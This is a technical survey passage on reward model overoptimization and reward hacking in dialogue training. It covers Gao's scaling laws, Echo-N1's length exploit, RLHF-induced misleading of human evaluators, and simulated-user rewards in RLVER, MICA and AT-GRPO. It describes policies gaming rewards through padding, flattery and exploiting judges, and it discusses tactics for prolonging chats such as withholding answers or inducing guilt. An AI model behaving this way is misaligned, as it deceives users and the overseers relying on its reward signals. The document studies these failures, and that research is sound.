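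The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the change in the gold score since the start of training is roughly

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where its derivative is zero. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, for example, the peak is 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7.4. The score falls to 0.98 at a divergence of 25, and the whole gain is gone at about 55. The smaller model's score would be higher there than at any earlier point, because it grows roughly in proportion to $d$ at large divergences.

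Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. Here the formula is

$$R_{\mathrm{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

with different constants. They chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach its peak, so a safe divergence for one method says little about another.

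Reward models that were larger or trained on more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty acted like stopping early, since it didn't change the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

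Random noise alone cannot explain the fall in true reward, which requires another kind of error, for instance errors concentrated in unusual replies that training makes more common. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the true reward were also normally distributed, replies with higher proxy scores would still have higher true rewards on average, though the true reward would rise less than the proxy score.

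The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgment, so these curves show how far one reward model's scores can diverge from another's. The divergence from people's actual judgments may differ.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

The same pattern appears in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

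Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different replies are independent and normally distributed. The gain in true reward, $\Delta$, can then be at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

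where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that a given reply is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. A developer with little data gains nothing by letting the policy drift further, and may lose by it. The logarithm also makes extra data a slow remedy, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

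They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold score, $\log M$ explained 99.0% and $\sqrt{M}$ only 80.3%. The results are therefore strong evidence that returns diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root itself. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled replies, so nobody has yet shown that the rule holds for a policy trained with GRPO.

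Developers can also collect new ratings of the policy's latest replies and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the divergence, but each round helps less than the one before.

In mathematics, researchers can compare the reward with actual correctness throughout training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not have access to the correct answers. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the judge's reward continued to rise. With an exact answer check as the reward, accuracy peaked at 77.3%.

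Kenton and colleagues then had the same policy play a critic, which argues against each solution before the judge decides. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The final version limits critiques to 150 words.

### Echo-N1 and the length limit

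*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed case in dialogue. Echo-N1 is an AI companion built on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers wanted to reward replies that suit a particular user's emotional needs, and they compared two kinds of reward model trained on the same preference data.

The first was WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter scalar reward model, which outputs a single number. It picked the better reply in 98.00% of held-out pairs. When the team used it as the reward, responses grew to the maximum length within a few steps under both GRPO and DAPO. WorldPM had learned to favour long replies because the preferred replies in its training data were usually longer and, as a manual check confirmed, often better.

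Reward and reply length rose together as the policy began to explore, spreading its probability over more possible replies. When exploration subsided, reward was near its maximum and replies were at their longest. The training curves show no initial period of real improvement before the exploit.

Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to the WorldPM reward. In the first, the reward was WorldPM's estimate of the probability that a new reply was better than a good reference answer to the same message. Reward hacking then began after about 4,000 training samples instead of about 3,000. They argue that superficial tricks are less likely to work when the policy has to beat a solid answer.

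GRPO's arithmetic may explain why this only delayed the problem. Subtracting the reference's score leaves the advantages unchanged, because the same amount comes off every reply in the group, but converting the differences into probabilities changes the spacing between replies. Suppose three replies score 2, 4 and 6 points above the reference, with the longest scoring highest. From the raw scores, GRPO computes advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the differences into probabilities of 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998, which give advantages of −1.40, +0.55 and +0.85. The longest reply still has the largest advantage, though it is smaller than with raw scores.

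The second change made the reward binary, with 1 for a reply that beats the reference and 0 for one that doesn't. All three replies in the example would get 1, so their advantages would be zero and the extra length would not be reinforced. This also delayed the hacking but could not rule it out, because padding still raises the reward when it makes a reply beat the reference. To focus the final training data on harder cases, the team also removed prompts on which the policy already reliably beat the reference.

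The second kind of reward model was generative, writing out a profile of the user and an assessment of both replies before deciding whether the new one beat the reference. With this model, the reward rose steadily and replies did not run to the length limit. Zhang and colleagues credit the generative design, but this run also used reference answers, binary rewards and a second reward for sounding human, so their experiments don't show how much the written reasoning contributed.

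### When the better test score belongs to the worse reward

The second reward came from a judge that decides whether a person or a machine wrote a reply. The team trained one version that sees only the reply and another that also sees the conversation. The version without context did better on the ordinary test and much better on a set of hard examples, some taken from an earlier run in which the policy had fooled a judge. But when the team used it in training, the policy wrote natural-sounding replies that didn't follow the logic of the conversation, so only the version with context was usable.

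| Reward model | Ordinary test | Second test | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPM (empathy, scalar) | 98.00% | 78.29% | replies grew to the length limit |
| Generative judge (empathy) | 93.30% | 69.00% | steady improvement |
| Human-likeness judge without context | 90.83% | 90.6% | natural but illogical replies |
| Human-likeness judge with context | 89.45% | 31.3% | usable |

The second test of the empathy models used replies from a model that had not contributed to the training data. The second test of the human-likeness judges used the hard examples.

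The figures for the two empathy models follow different scoring rules. WorldPM scores each reply separately, so the order of the replies doesn't matter. The generative judge reads two replies labelled A and B, and a pair counts as correct only if it picks the better one in both orders. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time under this rule and 50% under WorldPM's. The judge's score of 93.30% therefore means that between 93.3% and 96.7% of its individual verdicts were right, which is still below WorldPM's accuracy. On the unfamiliar replies the range is 69% to 84.5%, so the judge may have been better or worse than WorldPM there.

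The team had first tried leading commercial models as human-likeness judges, but they also mistook the policy's outputs for human ones. One output, a speech against secular morality, calls the user "the hero in my heart" and "the light in my eyes", and ends by repeating "you". Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it as human with 95% confidence, on the grounds that the repetition showed a person overcome by emotion.

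Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 models, an older family, to write long answers to factual questions, but measured the results with other reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate. Errors in those evaluators could explain some of the apparent advantage. *Echo-N1* supports a more modest conclusion, that a reward model's accuracy on existing replies doesn't show how it will behave when used for training.

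The evidence that Echo-N1 itself improved is also weaker than the evidence from the training curves. It beat Qwen3-32B in 79.9% of comparisons on the team's private empathy test, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. Gemini had also graded and rewritten the replies used to train the empathy judge, and had written the reference answers for training, so Echo-N1 may partly have learned to produce replies that Gemini rates highly. A panel of four commercial models also rated Echo-N1's conversations higher, partly for natural language, although the team's own tests had shown that leading models are poor at telling human writing from a machine's. On a private test of memory, consistency and common sense, Echo-N1 scored 34.6%, compared with 45.5% for Qwen3-32B. Supervised fine-tuning had lowered the score, and reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss.

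Responses also get longer in more ordinary chat training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO with a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's responses to a set of difficult user requests, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A variant that rescales the rewards kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra text was probably unnecessary.

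### DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward

The developers of DeepSeek-R1 took precautions against some of these biases. They had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, label training pairs for the helpfulness reward model by comparing the two responses in each pair four times, in randomised order. They kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset.

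A later version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper shows the helpfulness reward model's score rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, falls. The developers describe this as reward hacking. To limit it, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. They used no learned reward for mathematics, code and logic.

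The fall in programming skill is only indirect evidence about conversation. Optimising the helpfulness score damaged programming ability, but the model's conversational replies could still have been improving. The paper includes no human ratings of those replies over the same period, so it is unclear whether their helpfulness peaked and then fell.

### Can the same training mislead people?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) argues that ordinary training on human feedback can unintentionally make a model better at convincing people without making it right more often. In one task, the model reads a story, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In another, it writes programs. After the model was trained with PPO, human evaluators were more likely to accept its wrong answers, but its accuracy did not improve.

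Researchers who later examined the code for the story task found that the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The code cut each story off after the opening, and GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to answer the question in 88.6% of training examples. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the researchers repeated the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

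They then ran a corrected version with a general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. The reward rose as before, but accuracy also rose, to about 70%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but the earlier fall in accuracy must have depended at least partly on the older model or the original prompts.

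The original team replied that they had deliberately limited what the reward model could see, because human evaluators often have no time to check a long source. They also pointed out that they had never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving. The critics re-ran only one of the study's settings and did not repeat the experiments with people. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

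Given this exchange, the study is poor evidence about training where the reward model has the information it needs. It is more relevant when that information is missing, as it often is in conversation. If a user describes a quarrel with a friend, the reward model has only the user's account, so it can reward advice that sounds wise whether or not it fits what happened.

### How developers can detect the divergence

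To detect the problem, developers need to repeatedly measure something that training does not optimise. The reward rises whether or not the problem is present, and the reward model's accuracy on held-out ratings stays the same however strange the policy's replies become.

Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient to track how well the judge's verdicts match the truth on the policy's latest answers. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Plain accuracy could mislead, because a judge that accepts every answer is 75% accurate when 75% of the answers are right, even though its verdicts contain no information. In the runs without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily during training.

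The equivalent for dialogue is to have people rate new replies at several points in training and check whether the reward still matches their ratings. A second judge model is cheaper than human raters but less reliable, because it may favor the same replies as the reward model. Tests of unrelated skills can also give a warning, as the programming results did for DeepSeek-R1.

Developers can easily plot the average length of replies, the share that reach the length limit, the number of repeated phrases and the KL divergence from the starting model. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), which used GRPO to make a model less sycophantic, the first version gained reward at first, then collapsed into very short replies while its KL divergence climbed. Setting a minimum length stabilised the next version. A developer who watches only for overly long replies would miss this kind of collapse.

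*EvoRS* (2026) counted repetition in role-play conversations without relying on the judges that scored their quality. Models trained with four existing reward systems wrote longer conversations than the original model and were more prone to repeated phrases, repeated sentences or cut-off replies. The judges commented on circular dialogue, scenes that did not progress and models that took control of the user's character.

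Developers can also decide in advance which results would disqualify a model, so that they don't explain away a problem when the score is high. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) set an acceptable range of lengths before training a model with DPO to write more like people speak. The prompt asked for about 300 characters. The judge had preferred the shorter text in 68% of the training pairs on which its verdict was consistent, and the trained model's median output fell from 237 characters to 75. The model failed the length check and was rejected before any human evaluation.

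Short responses were harder to fix than to detect. Balancing lengths across the whole dataset did not help, because DPO learns from each pair separately. Even when the two texts in every pair were within 30 characters of each other in length, the median response was only 170 characters, because colloquial writing tends to be brief. Adding a small amount of ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the objective brought the median back to 213, within the acceptable range, and kept the spoken style.

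Counts of length and repetition miss failures that don't change them. A reply can be flattering without being longer or more repetitive, and the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested produced shorter replies that were more confident and less accurate. Someone therefore also has to read the replies and compare those given to different users. The comparison matters because most of the fixed replies in Deriu and colleagues' experiments were ordinary, grammatical sentences, and any one of them would have seemed fine to a reader who saw it under a suitable message.

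## Conversations of many turns and simulated users

A reply can score well by itself without helping the conversation progress. Some developers therefore let the dialogue model talk to a simulated user for several exchanges and compute the reward from the whole conversation. The group then consists of conversations instead of replies, and GRPO's arithmetic is less suited to conversations.

### One score for many replies

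Suppose a simulated user plays the learner driver, and the policy holds four conversations that start from the same message. The driver's moods at the end of the four conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.30. The conversations' advantages are then +1.39, +0.28, −0.28 and −1.39, and every token the policy wrote in a conversation gets that conversation's advantage.

In the first conversation, the policy asked what the examiner had marked down, made a hurtful joke about the driver's parking, then apologised and suggested a practice plan. The joke and the plan both get +1.39. In the last conversation, a very good opening question gets −1.39 because of something the policy wrote four replies later. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes the same problem in models that carry out tasks for a user, where a useful question, an error and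 the later repair all get equal credit.

The four conversations also share only their first message. By the third reply, one driver is laughing and another wants to give up driving, so the policy is answering different messages. *RTPO* (2026) argues that a whole-conversation advantage is therefore not valid credit for a single turn, because it mixes the effect of the reply with the state of the conversation before it and with what happened afterwards.

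This is a little too strong, because errors in credit tend to average out over many samples, as they do for the parts of a single reply. But each reply's credit also depends on how all the other replies in the conversation happened to turn out, and this noise grows as conversations get longer. Four conversations per scenario, a common group size in this work, provide few samples to average over.

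### Three ways to form a group

Developers can compare whole conversations, as above. They can also stop at each turn, sample several replies to the same messages, score them, and continue from one. Or they can build a tree, in which each reply leads to several continuations and its score depends on how those continuations turn out.

| Group | Same context for all replies? | Counts later effects? | Replies generated (groups of 8, 10 exchanges) |
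|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversations | only for the first reply | yes | 80 |
| Replies at one turn | yes | only if the score predicts them | 80 |
| Full tree | yes | yes | over a billion |

The first two designs take the same amount of compute, so the choice between them depends on the reward. Comparing replies at one turn is fair, but it scores each reply before its effect on the conversation is known. A full tree would compare replies fairly and account for their later effects, but it takes too much compute to be practical.

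Several methods fall in between. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) trains the simulated user instead of the assistant. It keeps whole conversations as the group but gives each turn an advantage based on that turn's own reward, using the mean and standard deviation of the conversations' average rewards. The turn advantages in a conversation therefore average to what GRPO would have given the whole conversation, but better turns get higher advantages than worse ones. This requires a reward for every turn, which a simulated user can supply.

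### RLVER

*RLVER*, from Tencent, uses the first design. Its simulated user comes from SAGE, a test of emotional support in which a language model plays a character with a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden wish. After each reply, this model writes what the reply was meant to do, whether it met the hidden wish and how the character feels about it. It then changes the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points either way, and writes the character's next message to match the new mood. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100.

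The developers wrote 500 training scenarios and 100 test scenarios, with eight kinds of hidden wish. In 66 of the training scenarios, the user wants to hear that they are not at fault, and in 57 they want sincere praise for what they did. Others want someone to listen, analyse the problem or give advice that works. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general 7-billion-parameter model with no special training in empathy. GRPO used groups of four conversations. In half the runs, the policy had to write private reasoning before each reply and got no reward if it didn't.

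| Model | Reasons first? | SAGE score | Ended at the top score | Ended below 10 | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | no | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO | yes | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | no | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO | yes | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 82.4 | 55% | 4% | 83.3 |

The best model came within about three points of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger commercial model, and its mathematics score fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6. But in small talk, which the training did not cover, it was still 21 points behind.

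Reasoning before responding helped under both methods, and much more under PPO. It is less certain which method is better. PPO scored higher with reasoning and GRPO scored higher without it, but on 30 test scenarios that the developers tracked during training, GRPO with reasoning peaked at 83.8 and PPO at 79.7. The figures have no error bars.

Models trained without reasoning drifted towards safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". The developers say that reasoning takes a model beyond such reassurance, but their own example doesn't clearly support this. A user complains that their boss called their idea shallow and cut them off in a meeting. The best model replies, "You are not alone in this", then promises to be with the user all the way and describes what they did as leadership. It never asks what the idea was. The replies earned a high score, perhaps deservedly,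 because this user's hidden wish was for praise and support, but a user whose idea really was shallow would have learned nothing from them.

During training, the models offered praise and deep empathy much more often, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Yet the user wants advice, analysis or help with self-reflection in exactly half of the training scenarios. This probably happened because the simulated user was easy to please. According to the paper's appendix, it might respond well to general encouragement even when the reply missed the user's goal.

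A stricter version of the simulated user reacted well only to replies that met its hidden wish, and gave fewer hints about what that was. It accepted 33.1% of the support offered in a fixed set of test replies, compared with 52.4% for the original. Training against it with PPO gave worse scores, 66.4 with reasoning and 19.8 without. Models trained against the original did better even when tested with the stricter version (59.6 against 44.7 with reasoning). The developers think this is because a weak model rarely pleases a strict user and so gets little to learn from. This is plausible, and it creates a problem for developers, because the simulated user that is easiest to learn from also accepts empty encouragement.

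### How verifiable is a simulated mood?

The V in RLVER stands for "verifiable", which in mathematics means that an answer can be checked against a known one. In RLVER, a language model reads a conversation, imagines how a character would feel and picks a number as the score. The developers call the scores deterministic because each change follows from written steps of reasoning. Determinism would make the scores repeatable, and the written steps make them easier to inspect, but there is no independent fact to check them against.

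The better argument for the score is that SAGE's results correlate with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy in individual replies. But these correlations come from models that were not trained to raise the score, and they may not hold for models that are. Accuracy on existing replies is a poor guide to what happens under training, as the Echo-N1 reward models showed.

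The evaluation has the same weakness. DeepSeek-V3 was the default simulated user in both training and testing, so testing could not distinguish a model that had learned empathy from one that had learned which replies DeepSeek-V3 responds to favorably. DeepSeek-V3 also classified the kinds of support in the replies. A language model's ratings of five broader skills, such as insight and guidance, all improved, but no people rated the conversations.

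The developers offer one test for reward hacking. Replies from the reasoning models did not grow longer before their scores rose, which is evidence against padding as the explanation but doesn't rule out flattery.

### MICA and rewards for change

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, reward each reply for how much it improves the user's state. They describe that state with three numbers, for how much the user still needs to be understood, comforted and encouraged to act. All three are zero when the user's needs have been met. A judge model estimates how each reply changes the numbers, and the distance still to go is

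$$\phi_t = \sqrt{x_t^2 + y_t^2 + z_t^2}.$$

The reward for reply $t$ is the reduction in this distance, $r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$.

Suppose a good reply takes a very upset user from a distance of 10 to 8, while a clumsy reply takes a nearly contented user from 2 to 3. If the reward were closeness to zero, the clumsy reply would earn more, because 3 is closer than 8. Rewarding the reduction in distance instead gives the good reply +2 and the clumsy one −1. Qwen3-8B scored 18.2 when trained with the closeness reward and 38.5 with the reduction reward, using an otherwise identical method.

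The rewards over a whole conversation sum to $\phi_0 - \phi_T$, the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, because the intermediate distances cancel. A policy therefore can't collect extra reward by upsetting the user and then consoling them.

A reply may matter most several messages later, so MICA combines two advantages:

$$A_t = \tfrac12\,\frac{R_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \tfrac12\,\frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad R_t = \sum_{i \ge t} 0.95^{\,i-t}\, r_i.$$

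The return $R_t$ is the sum of the rewards from reply $t$ onwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. MICA compares $R_t$ with the returns at the same point in the other conversations, which have mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. It compares the immediate reward $r_t$ with those of all replies in the group, which have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. MICA requires no tree and generates no more text than GRPO.

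The third replies in four conversations still answer different messages. Ignoring the discount, $R_t$ equals $\phi_{t-1} - \phi_T$, so it tends to be larger when the user was worse off before the reply. If two conversations both end at a distance of 1, but the users were at 8 and 3 before the third reply, the returns are 7 and 2. Some of that difference comes from earlier bad replies, which left more room for improvement.

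Zhang and colleagues trained four models on 727 scenarios, with groups of four conversations. The main test was EMPA, a benchmark that several of them had helped build, which has 30 private cases of up to 45 replies each. The third column of scores comes from a simpler method that standardises the same per-reply rewards over the whole batch.

| Model | Before | GRPO | Per-reply rewards only | MICA | Cases passed: GRPO | Cases passed: MICA |
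|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 | 11.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 | 21.0 | 26.3 |

GRPO had the same rewards as MICA but added them up into one score per conversation, so comparing the two is a fair test of crediting individual replies, which helps a great deal. The simpler method achieves between two-fifths and three-quarters of MICA's lead over GRPO, which suggests that having a reward for each reply matters at least as much as the particular mixture.

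The evaluation is stronger than RLVER's in one respect, because Qwen3-235B played and judged the users in training and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did both in the test. Replacing the training judge with either of two other models changed the average EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. But the judges tended to agree about the direction in which a reply moved the user (cosine similarities were at least 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), so swapping them would not expose a preference they share. On two other tests of emotional intelligence, the trained models gained 1.3 to 4.2 points over the untrained ones, compared with 15 to 42 points on EMPA.

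The judge may barely distinguish between replies. In one sample conversation, a user is delighted to have finally learned parallel parking. Over twelve replies, the model congratulates them, calls their insight precious, says they have made peace with their past self and describes their driving licence as a medal. The judge gives eleven of these replies the same marks, one point of progress on each of the three needs. If this is typical, much of the per-reply signal rewards warmth.

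*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses one part of this problem, that pleasing the user is not always the right goal. Its 2,222 scenarios include comforting the user, repairing trust after the model's own mistake, building rapport with a stranger and holding a boundary while the user pushes against it. Each has its own definition of success. When the model has to refuse something, the outcome is good if the user is less frustrated and still talking, even if they are still unhappy about the refusal.

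The final score measures progress from the starting state towards the target outcome and is capped at 1. If a user's anger starts at 80 and the target is 30, a fall to 55 scores 0.5 and a fall to 30 or lower scores 1. The model therefore gains nothing by making the user happier than the situation warrants. But the score still measures only the user's anger and trust, so it is reliable only if the simulated user doesn't cheer up just because the model gives in.

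Most of the 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested did well at comfort and rapport but struggled with boundaries. Their training method uses the final score as the outcome reward and redistributes credit among the replies based on changes in the user's state. It raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4 on their test, and by 12.4 points on SAGE, which uses a different simulated user.

### AT-GRPO and the wish to keep talking

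*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* rewards something easier to observe than a mood, namely whether the user wants to continue. Its simulated user is a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from real players' conversations with characters in an online game. It begins every message with a marker for continuing or for ending the chat. The reward for a reply is

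$$r = 1 - p, \qquad p = \min(2cP,\ 1),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the simulated user gives to the ending marker. The constant $c$ starts at 1 and reaches 1.2 after 100 training steps, so the user gradually becomes less patient. A 7% chance of ending the chat gives a reward of 0.86 at first, and 50% gives zero.

The paper's method, AT-GRPO, samples eight replies at each turn and looks some way ahead from each one, with two branches at every step. A reply's reward then becomes

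$$r' = \omega\, r + (1-\omega)\,\bar r_{\text{leaves}},$$

where $\bar r_{\text{leaves}}$ is the average reward at the ends of its branches and $\omega$ is 0.3, so the future counts for more than twice as much as the immediate reaction. GRPO then compares the eight values of $r'$, and training continues from one of the replies, chosen at random from those that did not end the chat.

The method saves computation by limiting how far ahead it looks. At exchange $i$ of at most $L$, it looks ahead $2\ln(L-i+1)$ exchanges, rounded to a whole number. With $L = 10$, that is five exchanges at the first, three at the seventh and none at the last. Because this distance grows with the logarithm of the remaining length, the number of branches grows as a power of $L$ (about $L^{2.4}$) instead of exponentially. By the paper's count, the method's tree has about 946 nodes, compared with 80 for ordinary GRPO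 and 4,096 for a full tree of only four exchanges. A training step took 39 seconds, compared with 24 for GRPO and 145 for the four-exchange full tree.

The conversation about the world blowing up tomorrow shows why AT-GRPO bases a response's reward partly on later turns. The simulated user's risk of leaving is 0.14 after the GRPO model's joke and 0.22 after the AT-GRPO model's sympathetic question. If only the immediate reaction counted, the joke would earn a reward of 0.86 and the question 0.78. But the GRPO model goes on to offer bubble tea and claims to have written down the user's office address, then can't say where the office is. The risk rises to 0.45, then 0.82, and the user leaves. The AT-GRPO model offers tips for looking busy at work, the risk falls to 0.17, and the chat continues. If the branches from the joke ended with an average reward of 0.30 and those from the question with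 0.75, the combined rewards would be 0.47 for the joke and 0.76 for the question.

The same example shows a flaw in the reward. Right after the joke, the user writes that life doesn't feel worth living, and the risk of leaving at that point is only 0.14. Somebody in despair may be very willing to keep talking, so the simulated user's prediction could be correct and the reward would still be high for a reply that most people would consider a serious mistake.

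The results with Qwen2.5-14B show the gap between a long conversation and a good one. The ratings run from 1 to 4.

| | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges with the simulated user | 3.91 | 4.11 | 5.23 |
| Exchanges with people | 4.53 | 4.60 | 4.95 |
| How engaging, rated by GPT-5 | 3.70 | 3.76 | 3.82 |
| How engaging, rated by people | 2.79 | 2.72 | 2.77 |

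AT-GRPO also made conversations with people longer, but the gain was only about a third as large as with the simulated user. The people did not find the longer conversations more engaging. There were only five raters, each holding 20 conversations with each model, so small differences in the ratings mean little.

The paper reports a higher overall human score for AT-GRPO (3.36) than for the model before reinforcement learning (3.24). This score averages four ratings and the number of exchanges. The ratings alone average 2.97 for AT-GRPO and 2.92 for the earlier model, so most of the apparent improvement comes from longer conversations.

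### When length becomes the goal

A reward for continuing the conversation penalises a model for resolving the user's request. If a user asks how to book another driving test, gets the right answer and says goodbye, the probability of ending the chat is high, so the reward for that answer is close to zero. In RLVER, the same goodbye can be the best possible result, because the simulated user thanks the model and leaves once its emotion score reaches 100.

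A policy can make users less likely to say goodbye by being enjoyable to talk to, but also by holding back part of an answer, ending every message with a question, or making them feel guilty about leaving. AT-GRPO's prompt tells the model not to use meaningless phrases to keep the user, and to include something informative in every reply. The reward does not include this instruction, so the score would not discourage a trick that kept the simulated user talking. When five experts played hostile, manipulative or suicidal users, AT-GRPO's replies scored at least as high as those of the other two versions. The training therefore did no visible damage there, but the test did not look for attempts to prolong a conversation.

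Conversations can also grow longer when nobody rewards length directly. As Zhang and colleagues shifted MICA's weight from immediate rewards to long-run returns, the average EMPA conversation grew from 26.9 to 32.3 turns, and both failed and successful conversations got longer. The number of cases passed rose from 8.0 with no weight on returns to 9.0 with equal weights, then fell to 8.4 with all the weight on returns. Zhang and colleagues regard the longer conversations as desirable because good support often takes time. That is sometimes true, but the turns added between equal weights and full weight on returns did not come with more passed cases.

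A player's wish to continue is a reasonable measure for a game character, whose purpose is to entertain, but a much worse one for a model that gives advice or comfort. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* improves on both RLVER and MICA by using rubrics that change from turn to turn. Its authors warn that such a reward could make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and could encourage people to rely on the model too much.

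### Exploiting the simulated user

A policy that interacts with a simulated user thousands of times can learn the patterns in its responses. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) notes that simulated users tend to agree with the model's mistakes, so a policy can get approval without doing the task.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) observed this kind of exploitation in agents that use software to carry out users' requests. The researchers trained against the same simulated user with two levels of randomness in its word choice. When the user was nearly predictable, the agent's training reward stayed high while its real ability at the tasks declined. The researchers suspect the agent had found phrasings that reliably drew favourable responses. Making the user's wording more varied prevented the decline. The researchers could see the problem because the tasks had checkable results, but the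 same decline might go unnoticed in emotional support.

The best evidence about how this affects real people comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. One kind was an ordinary language model prompted to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Two judge models, rather than the simulated user, scored each whole conversation to produce the reward.

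Then 283 people talked to the assistants and chose between them. The assistant trained against the role-playing model had earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained against the fine-tuned model to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained against the role-playing model 57.3% of the time. Training against a simulated user that doesn't write like real users can therefore fail to improve an assistant, even when the judges are the same.

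Models role-playing as users are too cooperative and orderly, while real people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get annoyed. Starting from real opening messages and adding personalities, such as an impatient user, both helped. On a benchmark built from real requests, these changes raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 55.4% to 61.3%, compared with 68.4% when a fine-tuned model played the user. A larger role-playing model made little difference, but a larger fine-tuned one raised the win rate to 75.0%. The advantage was greatest in creative writing and role-play, and not significant in mathematics or programming, where the quality of an answer depends less on the exchange with the user.

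Suh and colleagues also suggest that, before paying for a study with people, developers can cheaply test a policy on simulated users absent from its training. In their experiments, the assistant trained against the role-playing model did much worse with the fine-tuned one, while the other assistant performed adequately with both. RLVER's main results do not include this check.

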